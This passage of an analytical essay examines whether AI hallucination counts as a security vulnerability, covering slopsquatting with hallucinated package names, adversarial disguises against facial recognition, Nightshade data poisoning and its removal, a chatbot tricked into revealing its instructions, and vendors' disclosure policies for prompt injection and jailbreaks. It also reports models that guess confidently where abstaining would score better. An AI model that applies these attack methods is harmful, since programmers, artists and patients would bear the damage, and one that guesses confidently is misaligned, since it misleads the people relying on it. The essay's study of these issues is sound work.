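Choosing t means deciding how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer. Kalai and colleagues would ideally base the penalty on likely harm, but they think this impractical because harm depends on the application and its users. For a general test they accept somewhat arbitrary thresholds, as long as the instructions state them. The clinic has less freedom, because a wrong answer about a drug may be fatal while one about parking is a nuisance. It therefore owes its patients a higher threshold for drugs. Setting that threshold is partly a moral judgement, but once it is set at 0.9, a technician can test whether the chatbot keeps to it without judging whether 0.9 is right.

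Models don't yet keep to stated thresholds reliably. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of their paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models from late 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) on 4,326 factual questions, such as when a particular Mexican politician was vice president. The scores imply that the models gave wrong answers to about 28% to 47% of the questions.

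Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple precaution in which each model answered every question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 44% of the questions to about 14%, but its right answers also fell, from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the precaution. When the questions stated the scoring, the precaution improved every model's score. Without it, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so a program that answered "I don't know" to everything would have scored higher.

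Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, ran a similar test on twelve versions of small open models. At t = 0.75, all twelve scored worse than they would have by always abstaining. Moon then added a line telling the models to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain", and abstentions rose from 20% to 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. The small models responded to the wording and hardly at all to the stakes. The four larger models in the *Nature* paper did abstain more as the threshold rose, so stating the stakes may work better with stronger models.

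Patients don't state a threshold when they ask about their medicines, so the chatbot's default threshold matters more to them than its performance on such tests. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the model Gemma 27B, given no threshold, became more likely to abstain than to answer only when its confidence fell below about 39%. By Kalai and colleagues' formula, that would be the right policy if a wrong answer lost about 0.6 points and a right answer earned 1. Few patients would want a wrong answer about a drug to count for less than a right one.

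### Harm without an attacker

A false answer does no harm until someone relies on it. The patient has to believe the chatbot, take both medicines, and be someone the combination harms. A false answer can also reach someone through software. If the clinic's booking program reads the chatbot's summary of a patient's notes, and the summary wrongly reports no allergies, the program may pass the error on to a prescriber who never saw the conversation.

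Kalai and Vempala mention a documented incident in which lawyers submitted research citing court cases that a language model had invented. The lawyers believed the cases were real and had to pay a $5,000 fine. Nobody had set out to deceive them, and they could have discovered the mistake by looking up the cases.

The patient is in a worse position than the lawyers, who had the training and a professional duty to check the citations. The patient is ill, it is midnight, and the reply is as fluent as a correct one. Because it sounds confident, the patient may not think to ask a pharmacist. If the chatbot had written "I'm not sure, please ask a nurse", it would still have lacked the answer, but the danger would have been much smaller. The patient's moral vulnerability, meaning their dependence on advice they cannot check, is therefore part of what causes the harm.

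The wrong answer is a safety failure by Lin and colleagues' criterion of intent. The weakness behind it counts as a vulnerability only under the broader definitions, such as those in NIST's glossary that include accidents.

### How an attacker can use invented names

Programmers usually install packages, which are bundles of code that other people have published in public registries. The main registries are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, and anyone can publish there under a name that nobody has taken. When a programmer asks a language model for code, the model often recommends packages, some of which don't exist.

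In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens. They gave 16 models programming tasks and collected 576,000 code samples. Some tasks were popular questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the others from descriptions of well-known packages. The researchers identified the packages each sample needed, partly by asking the model that wrote it, and checked the names against lists of all packages in the two registries.

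Of the 2.23 million package names the models generated, 19.7% referred to packages that did not exist. The rate was 5.2% for the commercial models, all from OpenAI's GPT series, and 21.7% for the open-source models. In total, the models invented 205,474 different names.

Spracklen and colleagues then reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each. The same name appeared all ten times in 43% of cases and never in 39%.

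That repetition makes the error useful to an attacker. If a model invents a package name only once, an attacker is unlikely to guess it. If the name keeps coming back, an attacker can publish a harmful package under it and wait for programmers to install it on the model's advice. The attacker never has to contact the programmers or tamper with the model. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the name "slopsquatting" for this, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026).

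The obvious defence is to check whether a recommended package exists. This catches an honest mistake but fails against an attacker, just as Alice's checksum fails against a forger. Spracklen and colleagues point out that the attacker starts by publishing a package under the recommended name.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the study in April 2026 with the same programming tasks and five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names the models mentioned did not exist. The gap between commercial and open models had closed among these leading systems, but the lowest rate was no better than the lowest in 2024. Small models still do much worse. The eight models in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), some of them very small, invented about 25%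 of their Python package names, and about 12% when given relevant information from outside the model.

All five models Churilov tested invented the same 104 package names, so one harmful package could reach customers of several companies. Attackers seem to have made little use of this opportunity so far. People registered 25 of 2,282 invented names within about six months. One of those packages carried malware, and npm removed it. Churilov did not inspect most of the others, and some may belong to researchers or to people protecting the name. But the models also recommended at least 23 names that had hosted malware until the registries removed it.

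Whether an invented name is dangerous also depends on the registry. Four of the 104 names fall in a part of npm reserved for one organisation, so an outsider cannot register them. PyPI blocks some others with a list of prohibited names. A model could therefore go on inventing the same name after the registry had removed the danger by prohibiting it. This fits Armstrong's view that vulnerability depends partly on a thing's surroundings. It also means that the registry, as well as the model's developer, can fix the problem.

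### Security matter or ordinary defect

*Never compromise with vulnerabilities* places hallucination under "intrinsic security", which covers the properties of a model that determine whether a system behaves reliably, stably and transparently before anyone adds outside safeguards. It places privacy under "derivative security" because the harm from a leak falls on people outside the system.

The result is odd to a security engineer, because confidentiality is the first property in the CIA triad, yet leaks fall outside the core category and wrong answers fall inside it. The scheme sorts problems by where they arise, not by whether anyone is attacking. This may suit a team that wants one list of things to test before releasing a model. But "security" here means something close to "reliability", so the classification can't settle whether a hallucination is a vulnerability in the sense that involves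 an adversary.

Aydin (2025), in *CIA+TA Risk Assessment for AI Reasoning Vulnerabilities*, would instead extend the triad with two properties. Trust means that someone has validated the system's claims to knowledge, and autonomy means that people keep control of decisions the system helps them make. Aydin argues that an attacker can now corrupt a system's conclusions using only permitted inputs, while its files stay confidential, unaltered and available. In one example, someone feeds slanted information to an investment assistant over many conversations until its advice shifts, which conventional defences would not detect.

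Aydin lists "authority hallucination", the invention of plausible sources and figures, first among seven vulnerabilities of this kind. In tests that pressed models for references, a median of 93% of the document identifiers they supplied were invalid, and the median benefit of the countermeasures Aydin tried was zero. But a hurried student could apply the same pressure as an attacker. Aydin defines the field as protection against adversarial manipulation, and authority hallucination fits that definition only when somebody means to profit from the invention.

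It is also doubtful that the triad needs the extra properties. Lundgren and Möller quote an ISO definition of integrity as "accuracy and completeness". A false statement about a drug is inaccurate, so under this definition the triad already covers hallucination. But if integrity only rules out unauthorised changes, the false statement doesn't breach it, because nobody changed anything.

Lundgren and Möller object to longer lists of security properties because each new property excludes some secure systems, and their objection applies here too. A program that helps a novelist invent historical documents produces false claims, but we would not call it insecure for that. A spam filter that deletes messages without asking its user gives the user little autonomy, but it can still be secure. Trust and autonomy are desirable in the clinic's chatbot, but they look more like ethical aims for systems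 that advise people than parts of what "secure" means.

The opposing view is that hallucination is a defect of quality or safety, like a wrong dose printed on a leaflet. NIST's guide to attacks leaves inaccuracy out, and some vendors don't accept reports of false output as security reports. Kalai and colleagues attribute hallucination to facts that are rare in the training text and to tests that reward guessing. Neither cause involves an adversary, which fits this view. The remedies also belong to quality control: better sources, better tests and models that can abstain.

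This view is wrong about the invented packages. The error is a defect, but many security flaws begin as ordinary defects. A program that crashes when someone types a very long name is merely annoying until an attacker finds a long name that lets them take control of the machine, which makes the defect a vulnerability as well. Similarly, a tendency to hallucinate is a vulnerability in the security sense when an attacker can predict the false output and gain something from the people or programs that act on it.

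Under this test, some of a chatbot's hallucinations are vulnerabilities and others are not. Suppose the chatbot regularly sends patients with urgent questions to a pharmacy website that doesn't exist. A swindler could buy the address and collect patients' card details, so the clinic has a security problem even before anyone does so. The false reply about the two medicines gives a swindler nothing obvious to exploit, so it is a safety defect. It may still be the more urgent problem, because it can hurt a patient without anyone exploiting it, and the clinic should not give it lower priority because it is classed as a defect.

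### Indifference to truth

So far, a hallucination has counted as a failure by a model that otherwise gives true answers. The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater reject that description in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024). They borrow Harry Frankfurt's distinction between a liar, who tries to hide the truth, and a bullshitter, who doesn't care what the truth is. They argue that language models are indifferent to truth in this way because the models' purpose is to produce text that looks like human writing. In their view, the term applies to ChatGPT at least in a weaker sense, which requires no intention to mislead. They also object to the word "hallucination" because it suggests that the model is trying to perceive something and failing.

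If they are right, the same process produces both the true and the false answers about medicines, and nothing has malfunctioned when an answer is false. Looking for the weakness in particular false outputs would then be misleading. The mistake would be to rely on such a process for facts at all, and the people who present it as an adviser would be responsible.

One reply is that models respond to truth more than this account allows. When Spracklen and colleagues asked four models whether particular packages existed, three of them told real names from invented ones more than 75% of the time, including names they had invented. Gemma 27B was more likely to abstain when its confidence was low. A process with no sensitivity to truth would not do this. A defender of Hicks, Humphries and Slater could answer that a model can have a signal about truth without being guided by it, and Moon's small models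 do seem to ignore what they are told about the consequences of error. The evidence suggests that sensitivity to truth comes in degrees and that training can strengthen or weaken its effect on what a model writes.

Another reply concerns the word "indifferent". A person who makes up an answer about a drug wrongs the listener, because they could have cared about the truth and did not. If a chatbot cannot care about anything, it is indifferent only in the way a broken thermometer is, and the moral criticism has to fall on the clinic that chose to put it in front of patients and the developer that chose tests that reward guessing. Hicks, Humphries and Slater's account usefully directs attention to those choices, even if it exaggerates how little the models' output depends on truth.

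### Whether the limit is built in

*How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025) attributes confident false output to the transformer, the design behind most language models. A transformer produces each word by relating it to the words before it, and its training rewards text that resembles what people write. Later training rewards complete, polished replies. Ackermann and Emanuilov argue that such a system has to keep producing text even when it has nothing true to offer. Their example is a request to explain how Galileo's lessons influenced Aristotle, who lived many centuries before him. A model may comply because the two names and the subject of astronomy often occur together in its training text. They accept that current models would probably catch this error, but regard the improvements as filters that mask the limit without removing it.

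Their claim that a transformer cannot abstain seems too strong. A model can produce the words "I don't know", and Moon's models abstained on 91% of questions when given a one-line instruction for doing so. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that used a database of answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research, concludes that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer, but that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain.

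A chatbot that abstains on nine questions out of ten is safe but nearly useless. Ackermann and Emanuilov may be right that a model that answers a wide range of questions will always get some confidently wrong, at least without outside checks. But a permanent fault can still be a vulnerability. Prompt injection may also be permanent, and security engineers still treat it as a vulnerability and limit what a successful attack can reach.

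The clinic can treat hallucination similarly. It could have the chatbot pass every question about combining medicines to a nurse, or let it quote only from leaflets that a pharmacist has approved. A patient who writes at midnight might then wait until morning for an answer that the chatbot would usually have got right. Deciding how long a wait is acceptable to avoid a rare but dangerous mistake is the same kind of judgement as choosing t, and neither the transformer's design nor the presence of an attacker determines it.

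## Security as a means to ethical aims, and where the two conflict

The clinic guards its chatbot against forged letters and false answers mainly to protect its patients. Most published guidelines on the ethics of AI likewise treat security as valuable because it protects something else. This works well as long as the people a system affects also want it to be secure, but sometimes they have good reason to want it to be vulnerable.

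### Where ethics guidelines place security

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) reviewed 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines from companies, governments and other bodies and sorted their contents into eleven principles, none of which is security. They counted "security" as a sign of non-maleficence, along with words such as "safety", "harm" and "precaution", and found that some guidelines also discuss data security under privacy. Non-maleficence appears in 60 of the documents, but fewer may mention security, since a document that only urged precaution would also count.

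Tuovinen and Halunen looked at several well-known guidelines, which differ in where they place security. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation has a joint principle of safety and security, in which safety means avoiding "unwanted harms" and security means avoiding "vulnerabilities to attack". The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI places security under the prevention of harm and adds that systems must not be open to malicious use. According to PANELFIT, an online guide to AI and data protection, the group also lists resilience to attack as one of four parts of technical robustness, along with a fallback plan, accuracy and reliability.

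Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018), in *AI4People*, condensed 47 principles from six documents into five. They discuss security under non-maleficence, alongside privacy and "capability caution", meaning care about how powerful AI should become. They also say that non-maleficence covers both accidental and deliberate harm, since the aim is to prevent harm whether it comes from human intent or from a machine's unpredicted behaviour. On that view, the distinction between safety and security matters for choosing precautions but has little bearing on why to take them.

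Security is absent from Jobin and colleagues' list partly because of how they grouped principles. *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 200 documents and combined reliability, safety, security and trustworthiness into one principle, which appeared in 78% of the documents and ranked among the top five. Private companies favoured it most, at 87.5%, while civil society groups most often called for fairness. But a principle can appear on a list without being valued for its own sake. Jobin and colleagues report an argument that even transparency, the most common principle, is only a "proethical" condition, one that helps or hinders other ethical aims. Security seems to be similar, since encrypting a kidnapping gang's messages makes them more secure without making the world better.

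Tuovinen and Halunen conclude that security is a "necessary-but-not-sufficient" condition for several ethical principles and perhaps for all of them. They point out that an attacker can make a system biased by tampering with its training data, so fairness, like privacy, depends on security. Taken literally, "necessary" is too strong. If the clinic left the training photographs for its rash classifier where anyone could alter them, and nobody did, patients would still get fair treatment. But they would be relying on luck, and security gives some assurance that the treatment will stay fair even if someone tries to make it unfair. Security isn't sufficient because a classifier whose training photographs show mostly pale skin may miss rashes on dark skin however well the clinic protects it.

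The EU expert group takes a similar view. In the IT Law Wiki's summary, it holds that trustworthy AI has to be lawful, ethical and robust, that none of these is enough alone, and that ideally they work in harmony. The guidelines are less helpful when these requirements conflict. Jobin and colleagues found it unclear which principles should take priority and how to resolve conflicts between them. One source of conflict, according to Tuovinen and Halunen, is that ethics guidelines mostly treat security as a duty deployers owe to the people their systems affect, whereas deployers have traditionally thought of it as protecting their own assets. A clinic does both when it keeps thieves out of its records, but other deployers protect their assets against the people their systems affect.

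### Disguises against facial recognition

Facial recognition software typically turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers and looks for a close match among the lists it has stored. Covering enough of the face leaves the software too little information to find a match. Researchers have also made adversarial examples that a person can wear with their face still in view, including 3D-printed spectacle frames and stickers for hats and faces. Their patterns are designed to push the numbers away from the right match.

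The operator of a camera system regards anyone who tries to evade it as an adversary. Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, object that the people who resist a system "could just as easily be pro-democracy protesters" as criminals, and that the software can't distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber. They quote an announcement by DARPA, the US military's research agency, that machine learning must be "incapable of being deceived", and ask who would be doing the deceiving.

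The operator has a reasonable case when an elected government runs the cameras under laws that limit their use. A person who confuses the cameras overrides a decision that belongs to everyone, and makes it harder to find a suspect or a missing child. Some disguises also make the software identify the wearer as somebody else, whom the police may then question.

Tuovinen and Halunen describe a wearer with no criminal purpose as defending their right to privacy by opting out of data collection they never agreed to. Albert and colleagues add that there may be no other way to opt out, because organisations deploy these systems faster and more widely than democratic processes can respond. They mention Clearview AI, which collected photographs of faces from the public internet. When they were writing, anyone who wanted to be left out had to send Clearview a picture of their government identity document.

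The strength of the wearer's case depends on where the camera is and what else the wearer could do. The case is strong in a public square, where people have to pass the cameras to go about their lives, and much weaker at passport control, where the check has a specific purpose and other travellers rely on it. Several US municipalities had banned police use of facial recognition by 2020. A resident who can campaign for a ban has less need of printed spectacles, but a member of a minority that most voters want watched can't count on a ban.

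If an engineer fixes the weakness so that software recognises bank robbers behind patterned frames, it will recognise protesters behind them too. The engineer therefore has to consider everyone who is likely to wear the frames. Sometimes the weakness is useful without a disguise. Albert and colleagues describe EqualAIs, a project that alters photographs so that software is less likely to detect the faces in them, and suggest that photographers could use such methods to publish pictures of a protest without exposing the people who took part.

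### Nightshade and unlicensed training

A text-to-image model learns to draw from a very large number of captioned pictures. Developers collect many of these by scraping, which means using a program to copy material from websites, often without asking the people who made it. Artists can use a tool called Nightshade to alter a picture slightly before they post it. A painting of a dog still looks like a dog to a person, but a model may learn from it that dogs look like, say, cats. If the model learns from enough such pictures, people who ask it for a dog will get something else. Security researchers call this data poisoning. The paper that introduced the tool, *Nightshade* (2023), was funded in part by DARPA. It describes the attacks as "prompt-specific" because each is aimed at what the model draws in response to particular words.

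In security terms, an artist who has corrupted a model's training data is the attacker, and the model's developer is the defender. But the artist only changed their own picture and put it on their own page, and the developer used a program to take it from there.

That can't be a complete defence, because slopsquatters could say the same about the harmful packages that programmers install. The two cases differ in what the person taking the file is entitled to expect. Package registries exist for people to install from, so a programmer who does so wrongs nobody, whereas a developer who copies a picture after the artist has asked to be left out is ignoring a refusal.

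According to Tuovinen and Halunen, the Nightshade paper presents the tool as a way to correct an imbalance of power, because developers who ignore artists' opt-out requests face no consequences. The paper ends with the hope that such tools will encourage developers and content owners to negotiate licences. Tuovinen and Halunen add that even if scraping is lawful, artists have no obligation to cooperate with it.

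Critics can reply that sabotage is more than a refusal to cooperate, and that the damage may fall on people who have done nothing wrong. Other people repost pictures without the artist's request attached, so a developer who respects every request it sees, or a charity training software to describe pictures to blind people, may still pick up a poisoned one. An artist who sold pictures to a developer for training and poisoned them first would be cheating. So the artist's position is strongest when the picture carries a clear refusal, and weaker when the refusal has been lost or the artist has agreed to the training. The aim matters too, since somebody who used the same technique on the clinic's rash photographs to make a point would be putting patients at risk.

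In 2024, Tuovinen and Halunen called the law a grey area and thought that the US doctrine of fair use, which allows some copying without permission, might cover training models on copyrighted work. A ruling for the developers would make the artists' complaint harder to press, but it would not mean that artists have to supply unpoisoned pictures. Whether poisoning is lawful is a separate question from whether scraping is.

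The technical position had changed by the end of 2025, and not in the artists' favour. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes LightShed, a program that Foerster and colleagues built to detect and remove such alterations. It works on the assumption that the changes these tools make are more regular than the pictures they are hidden in. LightShed is a neural network trained to ignore what a picture shows and reconstruct only the added pattern. It then measures the pattern's entropy, which is roughly how much information it contains. If the entropy is above a set threshold, LightShed treats the picture as altered and subtracts the pattern:

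x_clean = x − δ̂

Here x is the picture as posted and δ̂ is the program's estimate of what the artist added. The better the estimate, the closer the result is to the original painting. LightShed accurately reconstructs the patterns added by several tools, including Nightshade-like ones and Glaze, which artists use to hide their style from models. It still works when artists combine tools or when the pictures are moderately edited afterwards. Tool-makers can respond by making their alterations less regular, which the 2025 paper explores. For now, artists who use Nightshade are relying on developers not to clean their data.

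A developer who runs LightShed defends a model by breaking the artist's defence, so engineers could call either party the attacker without making a technical mistake. That defence, an alteration to the picture, also matters to the argument about consent because it is good evidence that somebody didn't want the picture used for training. A developer could use LightShed to find such pictures and leave them out, but one who strips the alteration and trains on the picture anyway can no longer claim not to know that somebody objected.

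### Explanations that also help attackers

Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan because of a model's output. An explanation method can show her which facts about her counted most. If her postcode counted heavily, she can check that the bank has the right address, or complain that the postcode is standing in for her race. Floridi and colleagues consider such explanations so important that they add a fifth principle, explicability, to four taken from medical ethics. It combines knowing how a system works with knowing who is responsible for the way it works.

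Tuovinen and Halunen report research showing that explanations also make a system more open to attacks that degrade its performance or extract sensitive information. A fraudster who sees which facts matter most can work out which ones to fake. If the clinic's rash classifier marked the part of the photograph that decided its answer, a patient who wanted an earlier appointment would know where to retouch it. A large set of detailed explanations may also reveal information about the people in the training data.

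The refused applicant and the fraudster both ask the bank for an explanation, and the bank often can't tell them apart. If it gives neither of them one, the applicant may resort to attacking the model. Albert and colleagues argue that when a secret model decides who gets credit, an attack that extracts the model may be one of the only ways to find out whether it uses race or gender. They make a similar argument about membership inference, which tests whether a particular record was in a model's training data. It could help a person find out whether a facial recognition company had used their photograph, and so whether they could sue. But an employer might use the same technique on the clinic's classifier to learn that a job applicant had once been treated there for a skin disease.

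A chatbot's instructions can raise the same problem. Suppose the clinic has instructed its chatbot to talk patients out of asking for expensive scans, and a patient tricks it into printing those instructions and sends them to a newspaper. The technician would correctly record this as a leak of confidential information, but patching it would also keep the next patient from finding out about the instructions.

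The case for secrecy is that it helps protect people from fraud and data leaks. Honest borrowers pay for fraud through higher interest, and people whose data a model leaks may never have asked for an explanation. The case for openness is that nobody can contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it. Tuovinen and Halunen doubt that this is a strict trade-off, and think it mainly shows that systems with explanations need more careful protection.

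An organisation can give people some of the information they need without revealing everything to attackers. UNESCO's recommendation accepts that explanation may have to be balanced against privacy, safety and security, but it still calls for people to have access to the reasons for decisions that affect their rights. A bank could tell each applicant the reasons for the decision in her case and let an independent auditor examine the whole model. For court cases in which disclosure would be too dangerous, Floridi and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method of proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A bank might use one to prove that its model never receives an applicant's race. That wouldn't show that the model is fair, because other inputs, such as postcodes, may act as a proxy for race.

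Fear of cheating can also be an excuse for a poor model. If an explanation leads applicants to pay off their debts, the bank has got what it wanted. If they instead falsely enter "homeowner" in a box that nobody checks, the bank has learned that it was basing loans on unverified claims.

### Whether stronger defences help oppressors

Albert and colleagues make a more general argument about the whole effort to make machine learning robust. They start from a 1980 paper by Langdon Winner, who held that the design of a technology can favour one political arrangement over another. Winner's best-known example is the low bridges over the parkways between New York City and Long Island. He cited evidence that the builders kept them low so that buses couldn't pass, which kept out people who relied on public transport, mostly poorer New Yorkers of colour. Albert and colleagues think that defences against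 attack can work like those bridges. Their argument is roughly this:

1. Organisations that already have power, such as police forces, employers and landlords, use some AI systems to watch and control people who have less.
2. The people being watched often can't refuse, and can't vote the system out.
3. Defeating the system, or attacking it to find out how it works, may then be their best way to resist.
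4. A defence that stops criminals stops these people too.
5. So making the system more secure can make it more oppressive.

They also worry about escalation. In their scenario, a state uses facial recognition against a peaceful protest and the protesters put on masks. The state adopts software that recognises partly covered faces, so the protesters wear clothing with adversarial patterns. The state counters with a publicly released toolkit for making models robust, and the protesters turn to printed spectacles. Finally, the state gives up on faces and identifies people by their irises or the way they walk. At each stage, security engineers respond as they usually do when someone defeats a system, and surveillance becomes more intrusive.

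The scenario is hypothetical, and Albert and colleagues admit that it may seem far-fetched. And a state of this kind might start measuring how people walk as soon as the equipment was cheap, whatever the protesters wore. But the five-step argument doesn't depend on the scenario, and its weak points are elsewhere.

The conclusion holds for some kinds of security better than others. The people in a police database of faces gain when it is protected against theft, since a stalker or a foreign government could use it to harm them. They also gain if nobody can tamper with the records and turn an innocent person into a suspect. But they may lose from a better defence against evasion. So someone who accepts the argument has no reason to want surveillance systems to be insecure in every respect. However, the measures that keep out a stalker may also keep out a researcher who wants to know whose photographs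 the police used.

The third step also makes a weakness sound more dependable than it is. Protesters don't know when the state has repaired its software, and someone who trusts a pair of printed spectacles the day after a repair may be arrested as a result. The method also protects only people who have heard of it and can get the equipment, while a law against the cameras would protect everybody in the square. Albert and colleagues could answer that this is true but doesn't help people whose government will never pass such a law, and for those people the answer seems right.

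Methods that help a police camera see through a disguise may be closely related to methods that help a car read a road sign with a sticker on it, which pedestrians depend on. Ending robustness research to keep it from the police would therefore also withhold it from pedestrians. Albert and colleagues don't call for this, and their proposals mostly concern sales and use. They say companies should apply the UN's principles on business and human rights, refuse customers with poor human rights records, and not help clients harden systems against people whose civil liberties are at risk. They also say engineers should ask how customers will use the products they secure.

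They borrow these proposals from campaigns against the trade in commercial spyware, and they concede that voluntary measures have done little to overcome abuses there. They suggest that systems should log their use and any attacks on them, to make abuse easier to detect, but this could even do harm. If the operator is a repressive state, the log would show it when and where people tried to avoid being recognised. Another suggestion, that tools should switch themselves off when they detect misuse, may work for software that a company runs on its own servers, but it wouldn't do much for a toolkit that anyone can download and edit. The proposals seem most useful where a company has an ongoing relationship with its customer and could end it.

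### Why a vulnerable system need not be ethically worse

Suppose two cities install the same cameras to identify people who attend peaceful protests, and a cheap pair of glasses defeats the software in only one of them. That city's system is more vulnerable, but the city is a better place to protest, and its government does less wrong, if only because it is less able to. So a more vulnerable system isn't necessarily ethically worse. To show that it is, one must also show that the people a repair would shut out have no fair claim, or that other people's claims outweigh theirs. When a thief tries to steal a clinic's patient records, this is usually too obvious to state, because the thief has no claim to the records and the patients have a strong claim to keep them private.

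If systems are only ever secure for someone, the conflict is between people and not between two abstract values. On Lundgren and Möller's definition, the cameras are insecure for the protester from the day they go up, because they give the police access to her movements that doesn't suit her needs. The spectacles then improve security for her. This is a useful way to describe the case, but it doesn't remove the conflict, because the engineer still has to decide whose security to work on.

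It also doesn't follow that engineers should leave a hole open whenever someone sympathetic might use it, because other people will usually find it too. A trick that exposes the clinic's instructions about scans might next expose a patient's conversation, so the technician has good reason to close the hole. But the newspaper's readers also have good reason to want the instructions changed. If the clinic repaired the chatbot and kept the instructions, its system would be more secure, but it would treat its patients no better.

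## How companies sort reports into security flaws and safety problems

The patient who got the clinic's chatbot to print its instructions about scans sent them to a newspaper. If she had written to the company that supplied the model instead, someone there would have had to decide whether she had found a leak, a model that is too easily tricked, or only a bad clinic policy. Companies have rules for sorting such reports, and the classification affects whether the person reporting gets paid, who repairs the fault and whether other customers hear about it.

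### From a report to a warning

People who find a flaw in a product usually tell the company privately, give it time to fix the flaw, and then publish the details. Security engineers call this coordinated disclosure. Publishing at once would help attackers, and staying silent would leave customers exposed. To encourage coordinated disclosure, companies publish policies explaining where to send reports and which products and flaws are "in scope". Some policies include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who follow the rules while looking for flaws. Some companies also run bug bounty programmes, which pay for valid reports.

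The company may then assign a CVE number, as Microsoft did for EchoLeak. Many organisations scan their installed software for versions with flaws on the CVE list. A scanner that relies on the list will miss a flaw without a number. The CVE Program authorises suppliers, researchers, national response teams and companies that run bug bounties to assign numbers. Its rules, quoted in Semgrep's *The CVE program's new rules*, forbid anyone to base the decision to assign a number solely on the type of technology, including AI.

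A company can still refuse to assign a CVE number for other reasons. OpenAI's (2025) policy on these numbers covers technical flaws that could compromise confidentiality, integrity or availability, but not jailbreaks or hallucinations. OpenAI also generally gives no number to faults on its own servers, presumably because customers have no fix to install. Microsoft repaired EchoLeak on its servers, so a similar flaw at OpenAI might not have received a number. A missing CVE number is therefore weak evidence that a fault isn't a security flaw.

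### What 264 AI companies accept

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, by Yangheran Piao, Jingjie Li and Daniel Woods of the University of Edinburgh, examines 264 AI vendors' policies on reporting flaws. The sample came from product lists published by the market research company Gartner and left out firms that, like the clinic, only put a chatbot on their website. About 40% of the vendors ran bounty programmes, 16% accepted reports without paying, and 8% gave only a contact address or similar channel. The other 36% had no public way to report a flaw. Only 48 vendors, or 18%, mentioned AI problems in their policies.

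The researchers then counted how often those policies placed each kind of AI fault in or out of scope.

| Fault named in the policies | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improper access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

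The paper's introduction gives 17% for hallucination, but one policy in seven is 14%. With counts this small, a few companies could change any of these percentages considerably, but the difference between the top and bottom of the table is large enough to take seriously.

Wording also matters. When policies described a fault by the security goal it defeats, such as control over who can see data, 91% of the mentions were in scope. A doctored letter that makes a chatbot reveal a stranger's diagnosis is both a prompt injection and improper access to data, so someone reporting it would do well to say in the first line that a diagnosis was leaked.

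Piao, Li and Woods sort the vendors into three profiles:

- Proactive vendors (46, or 17%) say how to report AI faults. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, encourage such reports and explain how they judge them. Another 29, including Amazon and Apple, just add AI to their existing lists. The remaining eight, including OpenAI at the time, direct AI reports to a separate channel that pays nothing.
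- Silent vendors (115, or 44%) accept reports but have not updated their policies to cover AI.
- Restrictive vendors (103, or 39%) either refuse AI reports or have no channel at all.

The last label is a little misleading, because 96 of the 103 have no channel for any kind of report and only seven explicitly refuse reports about AI. Policies that don't mention AI faults are also hard to interpret. Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, has such a policy, yet it has fixed a prompt injection flaw that let attackers run their own code. The study is therefore better evidence of what researchers can expect before they report something than of what companies do afterwards.

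### Why vendors turn reports away

The most common reason, given by eight vendors, was that a fault had no demonstrable impact on security. Seven said the behaviour was expected from a language model, five said such faults were hard to reproduce, and four said the risk was low. Two said they could not patch the fault. One of them, OpenAI, argued that problems with models are not "standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly".

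Reproducibility is a fair concern, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. An engineer who sees a bad answer once can't easily tell whether a repair has worked. The claim that a fault is expected is weaker. A car maker that expects one tyre in ten thousand to burst still needs to hear about bursts and may have to warn drivers.

Google's policy says that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. The effects on the software are limited to that session, but someone who uses a jailbreak to commit forgery can harm other people. The difficulty of prevention doesn't explain why vendors treat jailbreaks differently from prompt injection, because most policies that mention prompt injection accept reports of it even though it may also be impossible to prevent completely.

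The vendors have a better argument. Piao, Li and Woods point out that nobody expects a spelling checker to stop improving the grammar of abusive letters. On this view, AI has brought a new expectation that products should prevent harm by their own users, and ordinary security practice has no method for meeting it. That is a reason to treat jailbreaks separately, but the expectation may still be reasonable, since a chatbot can help a forger far more than a spelling checker can.

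### A mismatch with public incidents

The Edinburgh researchers also compared the policies with 320 incidents up to the end of 2024 from the AI Incident Database that involved companies in their sample. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of the incidents, and misinformation another 15%. Yet only 5% of vendors accepted reports about such content problems. OpenAI appeared in about a quarter of the misinformation incidents and described such problems in its policy as "strictly out of scope".

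The database exaggerates the mismatch because it relies on news reports and public submissions. A chatbot that insults people gets into the news, while a company may quietly fix a flaw that let someone copy its files. It is also unclear whether more bounties would have helped with incidents that newspapers had already found. Piao, Li and Woods recommend that companies at least track content problems through a dedicated channel and share enough data for outsiders to study the harm, but they don't recommend putting these problems in scope.

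### OpenAI's two bounty programmes

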